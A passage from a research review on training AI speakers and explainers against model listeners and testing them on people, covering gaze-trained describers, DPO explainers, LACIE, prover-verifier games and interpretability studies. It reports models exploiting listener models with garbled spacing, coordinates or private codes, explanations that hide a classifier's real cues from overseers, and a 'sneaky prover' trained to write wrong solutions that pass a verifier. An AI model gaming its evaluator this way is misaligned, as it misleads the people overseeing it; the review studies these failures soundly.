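| Pointing listener, success only | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
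| Pointing listener, any hit | 85.0 | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Pointing listener, distance | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Pointing listener, first hit | 66.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Wright and Suhr report in their abstract that gaze training cut descriptions from 15.4 words to 4.0 and raised success from 75.2% to 80.0%, but the 4.0 and the 80.0% come from different speakers. The any-hit speaker reached 80.0% with 9.5 words, improving on the untrained model in both length and success. The distance speaker improved only in length, using 4.0 words, and its 75.5% success rate is indistinguishable from the untrained model's on a test of this size.

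Among the trained speakers, shorter descriptions generally led to more failures. The speaker trained on success alone had the highest success rate, 86.0%, but its descriptions averaged 18.1 words. Compared with the four-word speaker, it succeeded about ten percentage points more often but took the listener nearly four seconds longer per object. The extra time seems worthwhile for an overseer about to approve something irreversible, but not for somebody sorting thousands of pictures. People's descriptions succeeded 92.5% of the time with an average of 3.4 words, so the trade-off comes from these models and not from a limit on short descriptions.

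People seem to do this by choosing better words. For a bowl of sauce, a person wrote "bowl on bottom left". The untrained model used 20 words to describe the bowl's colour, border, contents and, at the end, location. The distance speaker was too brief and said only "Bottom-left". It was the only machine speaker that relied mainly on location, as people do. One of the researchers checked 50 of its descriptions and found that they had less padding but were more often ambiguous.

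The gains from gaze training were also uneven. The any-hit speaker improved on the original by 12 points for objects other than people in RefCOCO, an older collection of photographs that also supplied the eye-movement recordings. On the RefOI photographs with several similar objects, where a precise description matters most, it gained only 3 points (from 63% to 66%), while training on success alone gained 12. RefCOCO supplied half of the 800 test items. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) lists mislabelled targets and inaccurate boxes among RefCOCO's flaws, but these can't have affected many of the test items, since people found about 96% of the RefCOCO targets from human descriptions.

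It is less clear whether the eye movements were necessary. Wright and Suhr also trained a speaker on success alone, with a small penalty for every word. A machine listener, Qwen2.5-VL, found the target from 61% of this speaker's descriptions, which averaged 9.5 words. The gaze-trained any-hit speaker used about as many words and got 52%. Imitating people worked well too. After training on 1% of a set of 8,800 human descriptions, Molmo scored 60% with 3.3 words, and adding gaze training afterwards made it worse. Wright and Suhr didn't test any of these speakers on people, so we can't say whether they would keep their advantage. Gaze training also transferred poorly to other models. With the distance reward, the machine listener's success fell from 28% to 21% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 32% to 29% for PaliGemma, though the any-hit reward helped both. Wright and Suhr suspect that training settings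 chosen for Molmo didn't suit the other two.

### When only the machine understands

Some of the speakers did what Andreas and Klein had feared. The speaker trained on the pointing listener with the distance reward put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, and sometimes put spaces inside words. Wright and Suhr suggest that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. But they garbled the synthesised speech that people heard, and people asked to see the text in 9% of trials, about twice as often as for most other speakers. Another speaker trained on the pointing listener wrote only coordinates in just under 1% of its descriptions. These worked for that listener because Molmo has learned to read coordinates.

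Training on predicted human gaze reduced such tricks but didn't rule out exploiting the listener. When Qwen2.5-VL judged the descriptions, the gaze-trained first-hit speaker had the best combination of success and length in the main comparison, but with people it did slightly worse than the untrained model. Its reward counted a description as understood once the predicted gaze reached the target, even if the gaze was only crossing it on the way to another object. After first reaching the target, the predicted gaze stayed there only 37% of the time.

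Even when the describing model wasn't trained against it, a machine listener can give a misleading measure of how good a description is. With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, the untrained Molmo scored 43 points below people, compared with 17 points below with human listeners. Ma and colleagues used CogVLM-Grounding, which understated the gap instead. GPT-4o scored 23 points below people's spoken descriptions with that listener, and 32 points below with human listeners. Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because the machines had to draw a box that closely matched the target's, while people only had to click on the target. But CogVLM-Grounding also made mistakes. GPT-4o described one of several cookies as a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface. CogVLM-Grounding picked the right cookie, apparently because it was the most prominent, while people answered that several cookies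 fitted the description.

Replacing human listeners with a model can even reverse the ranking of the speakers. When the balls in Tang and colleagues' virtual rooms were placed at random, people found the target from 90% of human descriptions and 68% of GPT-4o's. Groma, a model designed to connect phrases with parts of an image, found it from 64% of human descriptions and 67% of GPT-4o's.

A smaller test suggests that some wording suits models better than it suits people. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people and four models each tried to identify which of ten flags a GPT model was describing. With five-word descriptions, people were right 85% of the time and the models 80% on average. With one-word descriptions, people were right 43% of the time and the models 47%. The GPT model did better than people with both lengths,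 so a developer who tested the descriptions on the same model would have overestimated how well people understood them.

### Can models follow people's descriptions?

A model standing in for a human listener should at least understand descriptions that people find clear. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, tested several models with public weights on records of human reference games, some eight years old and others newer. The best model picked the right colour patch out of three 87.5% of the time, close to people's 90.0%. When each option was a grid of nine coloured squares, it was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for people. One likely reason is that the models tended to choose the grid on the right when people described a position within a grid, as in "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue". *Referring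 Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that models often misunderstood negated locations, such as when a phrase says that something is not to the left.

If the listener model struggles with location, a speaker trained against it may be less likely to learn the short positional phrases that people prefer. Wright and Suhr's results fit this explanation. With the same distance reward, the speaker trained on predicted human gaze mostly used location, but the speaker trained on the pointing listener did not.

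Comparing models with the people in the original games can be unfair, because those people could ask questions and the models only read the transcript. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on conversations in which pairs of students matched pictures of dogs or baskets. The students made no errors, while the best model result was about 76%. However, people who overheard similar conversations in a 1989 experiment got about 80% right in the first round, so the best model was not far behind a human in the same position. The human overhearers improved to about 90% by the fourth round as they got used to the speakers' phrases, but none of the models improved consistently.

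High average accuracy would still not be enough if models and people failed on different descriptions. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, asked four models to identify one of 12 abstract shapes from descriptions that players had written for each other. Without any of the earlier conversation, the models did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing. After seeing earlier rounds with the correct answers, they reached about 80%, but they mostly had trouble with different descriptions than people did. When the conversation appeared in its original order, the correlation between the models' and people's accuracy across descriptions was between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. A speaker trained on such a listener would often be corrected on the wrong descriptions.

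Models are also poor at noticing when a description is unclear. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure which object a speaker meant, but the models often failed to do so, even in simple games. The people who saw GPT-4o's cookie description could report that it fitted several cookies. A listener model that always picks one object will sometimes be right by luck, and the speaker then earns a reward for an ambiguous description.

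## Explanations trained against a model of the listener

The speakers trained on predicted gaze had to describe an object that their listener could see. Explaining a prediction is harder because the reader has to work out something about the system, such as what it concluded or what it relied on, and can't answer by clicking on an object. Researchers have still tried training such explanations against a model of the listener. People often do better with the resulting explanations, but it is much less clear that they learn why the system made its prediction.

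### Explainers that take no account of the reader

Feng and Tan (2022), in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, used the RSA model to argue that existing explanation methods resemble "level-0" speakers. Their level-0 speaker, called S1 in the standard equations, plans for a literal listener. A level-1 speaker plans for a pragmatic listener, so it can anticipate that the listener may suspect an attempt to persuade, and adjust.

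Some methods don't seem to reach even level 0. A heatmap program, for example, never compares possible displays. Its designer made any assumptions about readers in advance.

Feng and Tan give the example of a loan applicant whom an AI system has rejected. The applicant mostly wants to know what to do differently. "Increase annual income by $5k" might be a good explanation, while advice to become two years younger or to earn ten times as much is useless. Explaining the rejection requires knowing which of these changes the applicant could make, even though predicting whether they will repay the loan doesn't.

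Feng and Tan propose two remedies. The first is to show people explanations and learn from their reactions. LIME, a widely used method, scores how much each word or image region contributed to a prediction, and designers often show positive scores in blue and negative scores in red. This assumes that every reader can tell the colours apart and knows what they mean. Feng and Tan suggest showing half the users blue and red and the other half green and red, then using their responses to choose the best colours for each person. If the developer records how helpful users think the display looks, training may reward plausibility, whereas asking users to pick the word that mattered most would reward identification accuracy.

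Feng and Tan's second remedy concerns the human-written explanations that developers use as training examples. For the e-SNLI dataset, annotators highlighted the words that mattered most for a label and wrote explanations for readers who would assume the author was human. Readers of an AI system's explanation know the author isn't human and may interpret the same sentence differently. Feng and Tan propose that annotators write as if they were the AI, for a reader who believes an AI is speaking. They also consider letting readers think the explainer is human, but warn of catastrophic outcomes if the readers found out.

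RSA's assumption of common ground is a problem for both remedies. The experimenters could arrange common ground in the three-object game, but Feng and Tan concede that nobody can be certain any exists between a person and an AI system. The system has to approximate the reader's beliefs, and the error is hard to measure. They also call it debatable whether an explainer needs to model the reader's reasoning at all, since a good enough approximation of the reader's beliefs might be enough. Their paper is a short proposal and has no experiment that could settle the question.

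### Training a speaker to convey a prediction

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization*, included a listener in the training. They applied their method to lung X-rays and also tested it on photographs of birds and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of common objects.

The method starts with a trained image classifier and leaves it unchanged. A second model, the speaker, receives the classifier's internal representation of an image and produces a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, marking each one true or false. For a bird, it might mark "has a yellow belly" as true and "has brown upperparts" as false. A third model, the listener, receives the list but not the image and guesses what the classifier predicted. The target is therefore the classifier's prediction, even if it is wrong, and the distractors are all the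 other labels.

The speaker's objective has two parts:

reward = fidelity + α × utility

Fidelity measures whether the claims are true of the image. Utility measures how well the listener recovers the prediction. At α = 0, the speaker only has to be accurate, and the researchers call it a literal speaker. Their pragmatic speaker uses α = 0.2. (Neither model carries out the RSA calculation. The listener is a neural network that learns from examples what this speaker's lists usually mean.)

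The fidelity score compares each claim's true-or-false mark with the annotations for the image. Most possible claims are false of any given image. For birds, only about 30 of 312 are true of a typical photograph, so a speaker could score well by listing things the bird lacks. To discourage this, the score gives claims correctly marked as false a lower weight, γ, which was 0.4 in the main experiments. Lower values led to more positive claims. The researchers also had to fix the length of the literal speaker's lists, because otherwise it could maximise fidelity by saying very little.

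Training alternates between the two models:

1. The speaker produces four candidate lists for an image, which make six pairs. The reward determines which list in each pair is better.
2. The speaker trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other one. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its previous version in one round.
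3. The updated speaker produces eight lists per image, and the listener trains to guess the classifier's prediction from them.

Then the cycle starts again with the improved listener. The α term can give a less accurate list a higher reward. Suppose fidelity and utility both run from 0 to 1. One list scores 1.0 for fidelity and 0.1 for utility, and another scores 0.9 and 0.8. At α = 0.2 their rewards are 1.02 and 1.06, so the second list gets the higher reward even though it is less faithful to the image.

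The table shows how often the trained listener recovered the classifier's prediction. V-IP is an earlier method that chooses informative claims one after another.

| Images | Possible predictions | Claims per list | V-IP | Literal speaker | Pragmatic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 26.2% | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet | 300 | 12 | 51.1% | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | not tested | 84.6% | 98.7% |

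Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time on the first two tasks and 50% on the X-rays. After correcting for guessing, the X-ray scores are 0.69 and 0.97. V-IP overtook the pragmatic speaker on birds and ImageNet when the lists were longer, so the speaker's advantage is in brief explanations. The speaker also needs only to know which of two lists is better, whereas V-IP trains directly through a known listener. Teneggi and colleagues point out that people could supply those preferences when no listener model exists.

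In these experiments, though, a program played the listener, including when the researchers adapted the speaker to different audiences. They sorted the claims into groups, such as clinical terms and their lay equivalents, and gave each simulated listener, like the "doctor" or the "patient", a preferred mix. A formula made the listener's guesses more random the further a list of claims was from that mix. The speaker learned to use the vocabulary each listener preferred, and the listener's accuracy stayed about the same.

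### The same explanations with people

The researchers then recruited 40 people on Prolific, who learned about five bird species from example photographs and had to pass three quizzes. Each participant then saw 20 lists of claims, without the photographs the claims described, and decided which species each list was about. The researchers called the species Bird A to Bird E so that a name like "black-and-white warbler" couldn't give the answer away. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

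The lists came from five sources: a random speaker, V-IP, the literal speaker, the pragmatic speaker, and a pragmatic "topic" speaker adapted to a listener interested only in heads, colours and patterns. Over all the species, the pragmatic speakers improved people's accuracy, and the topic speaker helped most.

The results varied widely between species. For the American goldfinch, people were right 6% of the time with the literal speaker, 52% with the pragmatic speaker and 79% with the topic speaker. The literal speaker listed features like a cone-shaped bill and a plain belly but never mentioned that the bird was yellow. The pragmatic speaker mentioned yellow, but its list could also describe a Wilson's warbler. Only the topic speaker added the black wings and black forehead. For Wilson's warbler, people were right 44% of the time with the literal speaker, 60% with the pragmatic speaker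 and 36% with the topic speaker. Claims about the bill helped people recognise this bird, and the topic speaker had learned to leave them out.

For the black-and-white warbler, people got 71% right with the pragmatic speaker, 80% with V-IP and 94% with the topic speaker, the only one of the three to mention striped wings. Each percentage is based on about 32 answers, so a gap like the one between 44% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

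The researchers ran this study to check that a listener model's success carries over to people. They conclude that it does, but the comparison below is less encouraging.

| Bird | Speaker | Listener model correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | Pragmatic | 100% | 52% |
| American goldfinch | Topic | 96% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | Pragmatic | 83% | 60% |
| Wilson's warbler | Topic | 96% | 36% |
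| Black-and-white warbler | Pragmatic | 100% | 71% |
| Black-and-white warbler | Topic | 87% | 94% |

People did worse than the listener model in five of the six rows, even though they chose among 5 species and the model chose among 200. The researchers had also picked species on which the listener models did well, so we don't know how people would have done on species on which the models did poorly. The study shows that training against a listener model gave people better explanations than training for accuracy alone, but the listener model's score is a poor guide to how much better they were.

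### Recovering the prediction without its cause

A speaker can help a listener guess a system's prediction without explaining how the system reached it. Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by the garden feeder behind them. A speaker that can predict the answer "goldfinch" from the classifier's representation can list a yellow belly and black wings. Both claims are true, and the speaker gets the maximum score because the listener guesses "goldfinch". But an overseer would wrongly believe that the classifier relies on plumage.

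Fidelity doesn't help here because it measures whether claims are true of the image, not whether they are faithful to the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that the speaker is free to say anything accurate, and they contrast their work with methods that look for the concepts a classifier uses internally. They suggest that a later version could count only concepts that statistical tests connect to the classifier's predictions. That would be an improvement, though a concept can be statistically connected to a prediction without causing it.

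The researchers do offer evidence that the explanations carry some information about the classifier. The pragmatic listener tended to do well on the classes where the classifier was accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.58 for birds and 0.73 for ImageNet, compared with 0.25 and 0.41 for the literal listener. The researchers consider this nontrivial because neither the speaker nor the listener had seen the correct labels. But a bird with unmistakable markings is easy to both classify and describe, and that alone could produce a correlation.

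The X-ray results show how the objective could mislead an overseer. The classifier predicted whether a scan showed signs of lung opacity (cloudy areas), and it was wrong on 51 of the 234 test scans. The listener failed to recover the classifier's prediction on only 3 scans, so it must have recovered at least 48 of the 51 wrong predictions from lists of other clinical findings. The pragmatic speaker's claims were also less accurate than the literal speaker's on this dataset, whereas on birds there was little difference.

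This objective rewards the speaker when the listener guesses the classifier's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. It therefore favours findings slanted towards the prediction, whereas a doctor checking the scan would be better off with findings that contradicted a wrong prediction.

### Private codes

A speaker and a listener that train together can also develop a code that nobody else understands. Suppose a speaker says "black eye" for every goldfinch and "yellow belly" for every Wilson's warbler. Both birds have black eyes and yellow bellies, so every description is true. A listener trained with this speaker will always pick the right bird, but a person who knows the birds and not the code will be right only half the time.

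The undated blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* gives a formula for the value of an explanation that makes the problem easy to see. For a listener who can't see the image, it comes down to

P(prediction | explanation) = P(prediction) × P(explanation | prediction) / P(explanation)

The fraction on the right measures how much more often the speaker gives this explanation for this prediction than in general. If the speaker says "black eye" for all goldfinches and no warblers, and the two birds are equally common, the fraction is 1 / 0.5, so the listener's probability of "goldfinch" doubles from 0.5 to 1. The formula doesn't take into account what "black eye" means, so any phrase will work as long as the speaker uses it for only one prediction.

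The fidelity term rules out the crudest codes, such as calling every goldfinch red, but it can't rule out codes that work by choosing which true claims to make. With about 30 true claims per bird, the speaker can form 593,775 different sets of six, far more than it needs to distinguish 200 species. The speaker can also trade some fidelity for utility, as its less accurate claims about X-rays suggest.

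Something like this seems to have happened with the birds. The pragmatic speaker's lists for different photographs of the same species resembled each other more than the human annotations of those photographs did. The researchers found this unsurprising, because using a constant explanation for each label is one way for a speaker to cooperate with a listener. Some repetition is reasonable, since goldfinches look alike. But if the speaker gives nearly the same list for every goldfinch, the list identifies the label but gives little information about the particular photograph.

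The goldfinch result suggests the same thing. The listener model was always right when given a list that people found ambiguous, so it must have used something they missed. This might have been a real difference between the species, such as how often short bills go with yellow bellies, or a habit of the speaker. We can't tell which from these experiments.

Codes are less likely if the listener can't adapt. The blog post suggests training a guesser on human explanations, freezing it, and then training the explainer to help it while staying close to the way people explain. A frozen guesser can't learn the explainer's habits, but the explainer can still exploit the guesser's mistakes, as some of Wright and Suhr's speakers did. Keeping the explainer close to human wording also limits this, but it may then copy explanations that people wrote about their own reasons, not the model's. The post also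 describes a simpler design in which a single model writes an explanation and is rewarded when its answer is right. This design lacks such protection because it has no separate guesser.

Testing on new people is the most direct check, because they haven't had a chance to learn the code. But overseers who work with the same system for months could learn how it uses words and do well on the test without understanding those words as an outsider would. This might not matter for recognising birds, but a new colleague reading the same explanations would misunderstand them.

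### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used DPO with a modelled listener before this work on image explanations did, but its target was whether an answer is right. Language models often state wrong answers confidently, and someone who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how sure the model sounds.

The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small model with public weights, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy acted as the listener and judged whether to accept each answer. They told it to ignore what it knew and, because it didn't do this reliably, replaced the answer itself with a placeholder. That left the listener with cues such as hedging, tone and added detail. The training then ranked the four possible outcomes:

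| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| Right answer, listener accepts | Best, tied |
| Wrong answer, listener rejects | Best, tied |
| Right answer, listener rejects | Second |
| Wrong answer, listener accepts | Worst |

The listener was not trained with the speaker, so the two could not develop a shared code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also mention earlier work on what they call "semantic drift", in which words in a speaker-listener game depart from their ordinary meanings.

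Five Mechanical Turk workers judged the model's answers to 100 questions before and after training. The researchers removed questions to which a worker already knew the answer, which left 79 judgements for the original model and 78 for the trained one. Both sets contained 37 right answers, so the model was no more accurate after training. Workers accepted 31 of the right answers before training and 30 after, but the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17. Their decisions were correct 52% of the time with the original model and 69% with the trained one.

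The test was small, with five workers and fewer than 80 judgements per model. Some of the improvement may also come from the trained model admitting ignorance, which is useful behaviour but produces answers that are easy to reject. In a separate test with the listener model, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, compared with under 1% before training.

The test with people also did not include a model trained only for correct answers, without a listener. That training might have helped as well. The listener model gave a right answer a higher chance of acceptance than a wrong one in about 54% of comparisons for the original model, 58% after training for correctness and 74% after training with the listener. This suggests that the listener mattered, but nobody checked this with people.

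The trained model's confidence could also be grating. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December, with a stated confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that people might not want such a teammate.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They use "legibility" to mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check. A legible solution doesn't have to reflect how the model found the answer, and they say that a solution can be legible without explaining the model.

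They tried this because training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to read. The model learned to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

In each round of the alternative training, the small model (the verifier) first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The large model (the prover) then learned to write solutions that the verifier would score highly, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" role. In the next round, a fresh copy of the verifier trained on solutions from all earlier rounds, including the incorrect ones that earlier verifiers had scored highly.

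With V′ for the verifier's score of a solution minus the average score of the same prover's attempts at that problem, the reward was

- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution's correctness suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and its correctness doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

The sneaky prover makes private codes harder to sustain. If the verifier starts scoring solutions higher when they open with a particular phrase, the sneaky prover can earn rewards by using that phrase in wrong solutions. The next verifier trains on these and learns that the phrase doesn't indicate a correct solution. A signal therefore lasts only if it is hard to produce without a correct solution. The speaker that described birds was trained without an opponent of this kind.

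The defence did not yet work in the first round, when the two roles wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier could do well by recognising the helpful style without checking any mathematics. By the last round, the small model did barely better than chance. With another reward, which put giving the correct or incorrect answer that the role required ahead of persuasiveness, the styles stayed easy to distinguish throughout. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the verifier improved less steadily with that reward.

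Training also depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train each model. Training worked when the verifier was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, but the solutions degenerated when it was a ten-thousandth. In one problem, the correct answer was that a girl's father is 45, but the prover wrote at length about defining useful notation and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. Solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so size may not fully explain these results.

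In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Half the solutions were correct, and the contractors made 15,983 judgements in total. They became slower and less accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as those of the model before training. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the model before training, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

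Training for legibility may reduce accuracy less than it appears to, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. A second model could instead rewrite the working for readers. The comparison also depends on when training stops. The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier and had a less accurate model that people could still follow.

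The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would be important because it would mean that errors that fool a small model also fool people. But the evidence comes from a pilot with only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The main study has firmer evidence, but only for the helpful prover and only for readers in a hurry. An overseer with ten minutes per solution might catch errors the contractors missed and follow some of the solutions they found unreadable.

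## Matching a heatmap or an internal feature to what it stands for

Many explanations are pictures rather than written solutions, and readers have to work out what they mean. For instance, a heatmap over a photograph of a bird might colour the head without showing whether the classifier responded to the shape of the bill, the colour of the throat or the leaves behind them. Researchers also try to explain single units, the small parts of a network that become active for some inputs and not others. They show people images or texts that activate a unit, or give the unit a short written label, and people have to work out what else would activate it.

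### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

For HIVE, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, on four ways of explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM adds a heatmap to an existing classifier. BagNet is a classifier that makes a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each and predicts the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the photograph with small patches from training photographs, so their explanations amount to a claim that part of one bird resembles part of another.

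In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. For photographs of birds, they accepted most predictions of both kinds:

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

If right and wrong predictions were equally common, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps would judge 52.6% of the predictions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so some people may simply have assumed that the classifier was usually right.

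Accuracy in the four-option task varied widely around the 40% figure. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds found the correct species 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right. When it had been wrong, which is when an overseer most needs the heatmap, they found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four species the classifier had chosen. With BagNet, people only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue, but they were correct just 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. A short program could get every answer right by adding up each heatmap's values, since BagNet's heatmaps show exactly what its prediction depends on. People probably struggled because the four heatmaps looked so similar.

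For the patch-matching method ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no relation to the model's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06), so a reader who agreed that two patches matched might have had a different resemblance in mind. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' scores and sorted the patches by class, which isn't how many of these classifiers work. This criticism is fair for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results but doesn't affect the heatmap results. However, people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full explanations of up to ten decisions overwhelming. Kim and colleagues left participants only the last two decisions in the four-option task, and participants still chose correctly just 33.8% of the time.

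### Picking the image that activates a unit

A unit in an image classifier computes a number for each image, called its activation, which is high when the image contains whatever the unit responds to. To find out what that is, researchers usually look at the photographs that produce the highest activations. They can also make a synthetic image, called a feature visualization, by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation.

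Many researchers expected synthetic images to show what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs, because a synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier, and nine with very low activations. People then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit; the other had a very low activation. The researchers could determine the right answer from the unit's activations.

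Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% with synthetic images, or 0.84 and 0.64 after correcting for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the examples must have helped. In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with such networks did no better than those who weren't. With one example image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 65% for a synthetic image.

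The researchers made the task as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the extremes of activation. People could also succeed without knowing what caused the activation. For example, someone who sees nine photographs of dogs and then picks the new photograph of a dog will be right even if the unit responds only to eyes.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understood what causes a unit to activate. People saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each partly covered by a square patch. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

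Fifty Mechanical Turk workers took each of five versions of the test. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% of the time with ordinary photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. A group that saw no examples was right 60% of the time, so the examples added only about seven percentage points, and synthetic images had no clear advantage. The 60% is a better baseline than the 50% for guessing because people can work out that hiding a dog probably matters more than hiding the sky. Always choosing the copy that showed more of the main object would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the workers. Some pairs may have been hard even for somebody who understood the unit, though, because a fixed square can't cover a cause exactly.

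Both studies used GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no sign that larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be if they divide the work among more units. They ran the test with two new photographs on 767 units from nine models. The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, Mechanical Turk workers were right about 80% of the time for every model, and no model beat GoogLeNet.

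The same study shows how much these scores depend on extreme images. For two of the models, the researchers took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and to nearly 50% when they were synthetic images. Such a photograph activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so most images an overseer would encounter are even harder. The units people found easiest in the original test weren't reliably the easiest in the harder one.

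Such tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures.

### Labels for the features of language models

A single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one time. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

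Some researchers now doubt that neurons mix so many functions. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi describes reactions ranging from euphoria to indifference in *I Can See Everything*.

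An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write the labels and another to test them. The labelling model saw 40 short texts in which a feature was active, with the activating words marked. It described one feature, active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", in terms of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

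The scoring model then had to use the label to recognise new cases. In an older method called simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that need less compute, called detection and fuzzing. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) later removed the label and asked readers to pick out an intruder, a text that does not activate the feature, from among texts that do.

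| Test | What the reader gets | Question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A label and a text | Is the feature active anywhere in this text? | 50% |
| Fuzzing | A label and a text with some words marked | Do the marked words activate the feature? | 50% |
| Intruder | Five texts and no label | Which text doesn't activate the feature? | 20% |

Suppose the label is "words about going back", and the scoring model reads 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. It answers yes to 80 of the activating texts and to 10 of the others, so it is right on 80% of one group and 90% of the other. The detection score is the average:

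(0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

After correcting for guessing, this is 0.70. Even with a score that high, most texts that fit the label outside the test would not activate the feature, because activating texts are much rarer there. Paulo and colleagues put them at less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for a typical SAE feature. In a million ordinary texts, at most about 100 would activate the feature, and the scoring model would mark 80 of these as fitting the label. It would also mark 10% of the remaining 999,900, or 99,990 texts, as fitting. For every text that fit the label and activated the feature, about 1,250 would fit the label without activating it.

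An overseer who infers from a text about going back that the feature is active would therefore almost always be wrong. The label is much more useful to an overseer who already knows the feature is active and wants to know why, because it fits 80% of the texts that activate the feature.

As with image units, a label that describes a feature's strongest activations may not describe weaker ones. When the model wrote labels from only the most strongly activating texts, the labels were more specific but missed more of the texts that activated the feature weakly.

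A label based on activating texts may also leave out what the feature does. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activated it, and the detection score was only 0.6. An overseer who wanted to change the model's behaviour would need to know the feature's effect. Researchers can find this by activating the feature themselves and reading what the model writes.

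### Do the scores agree with people?

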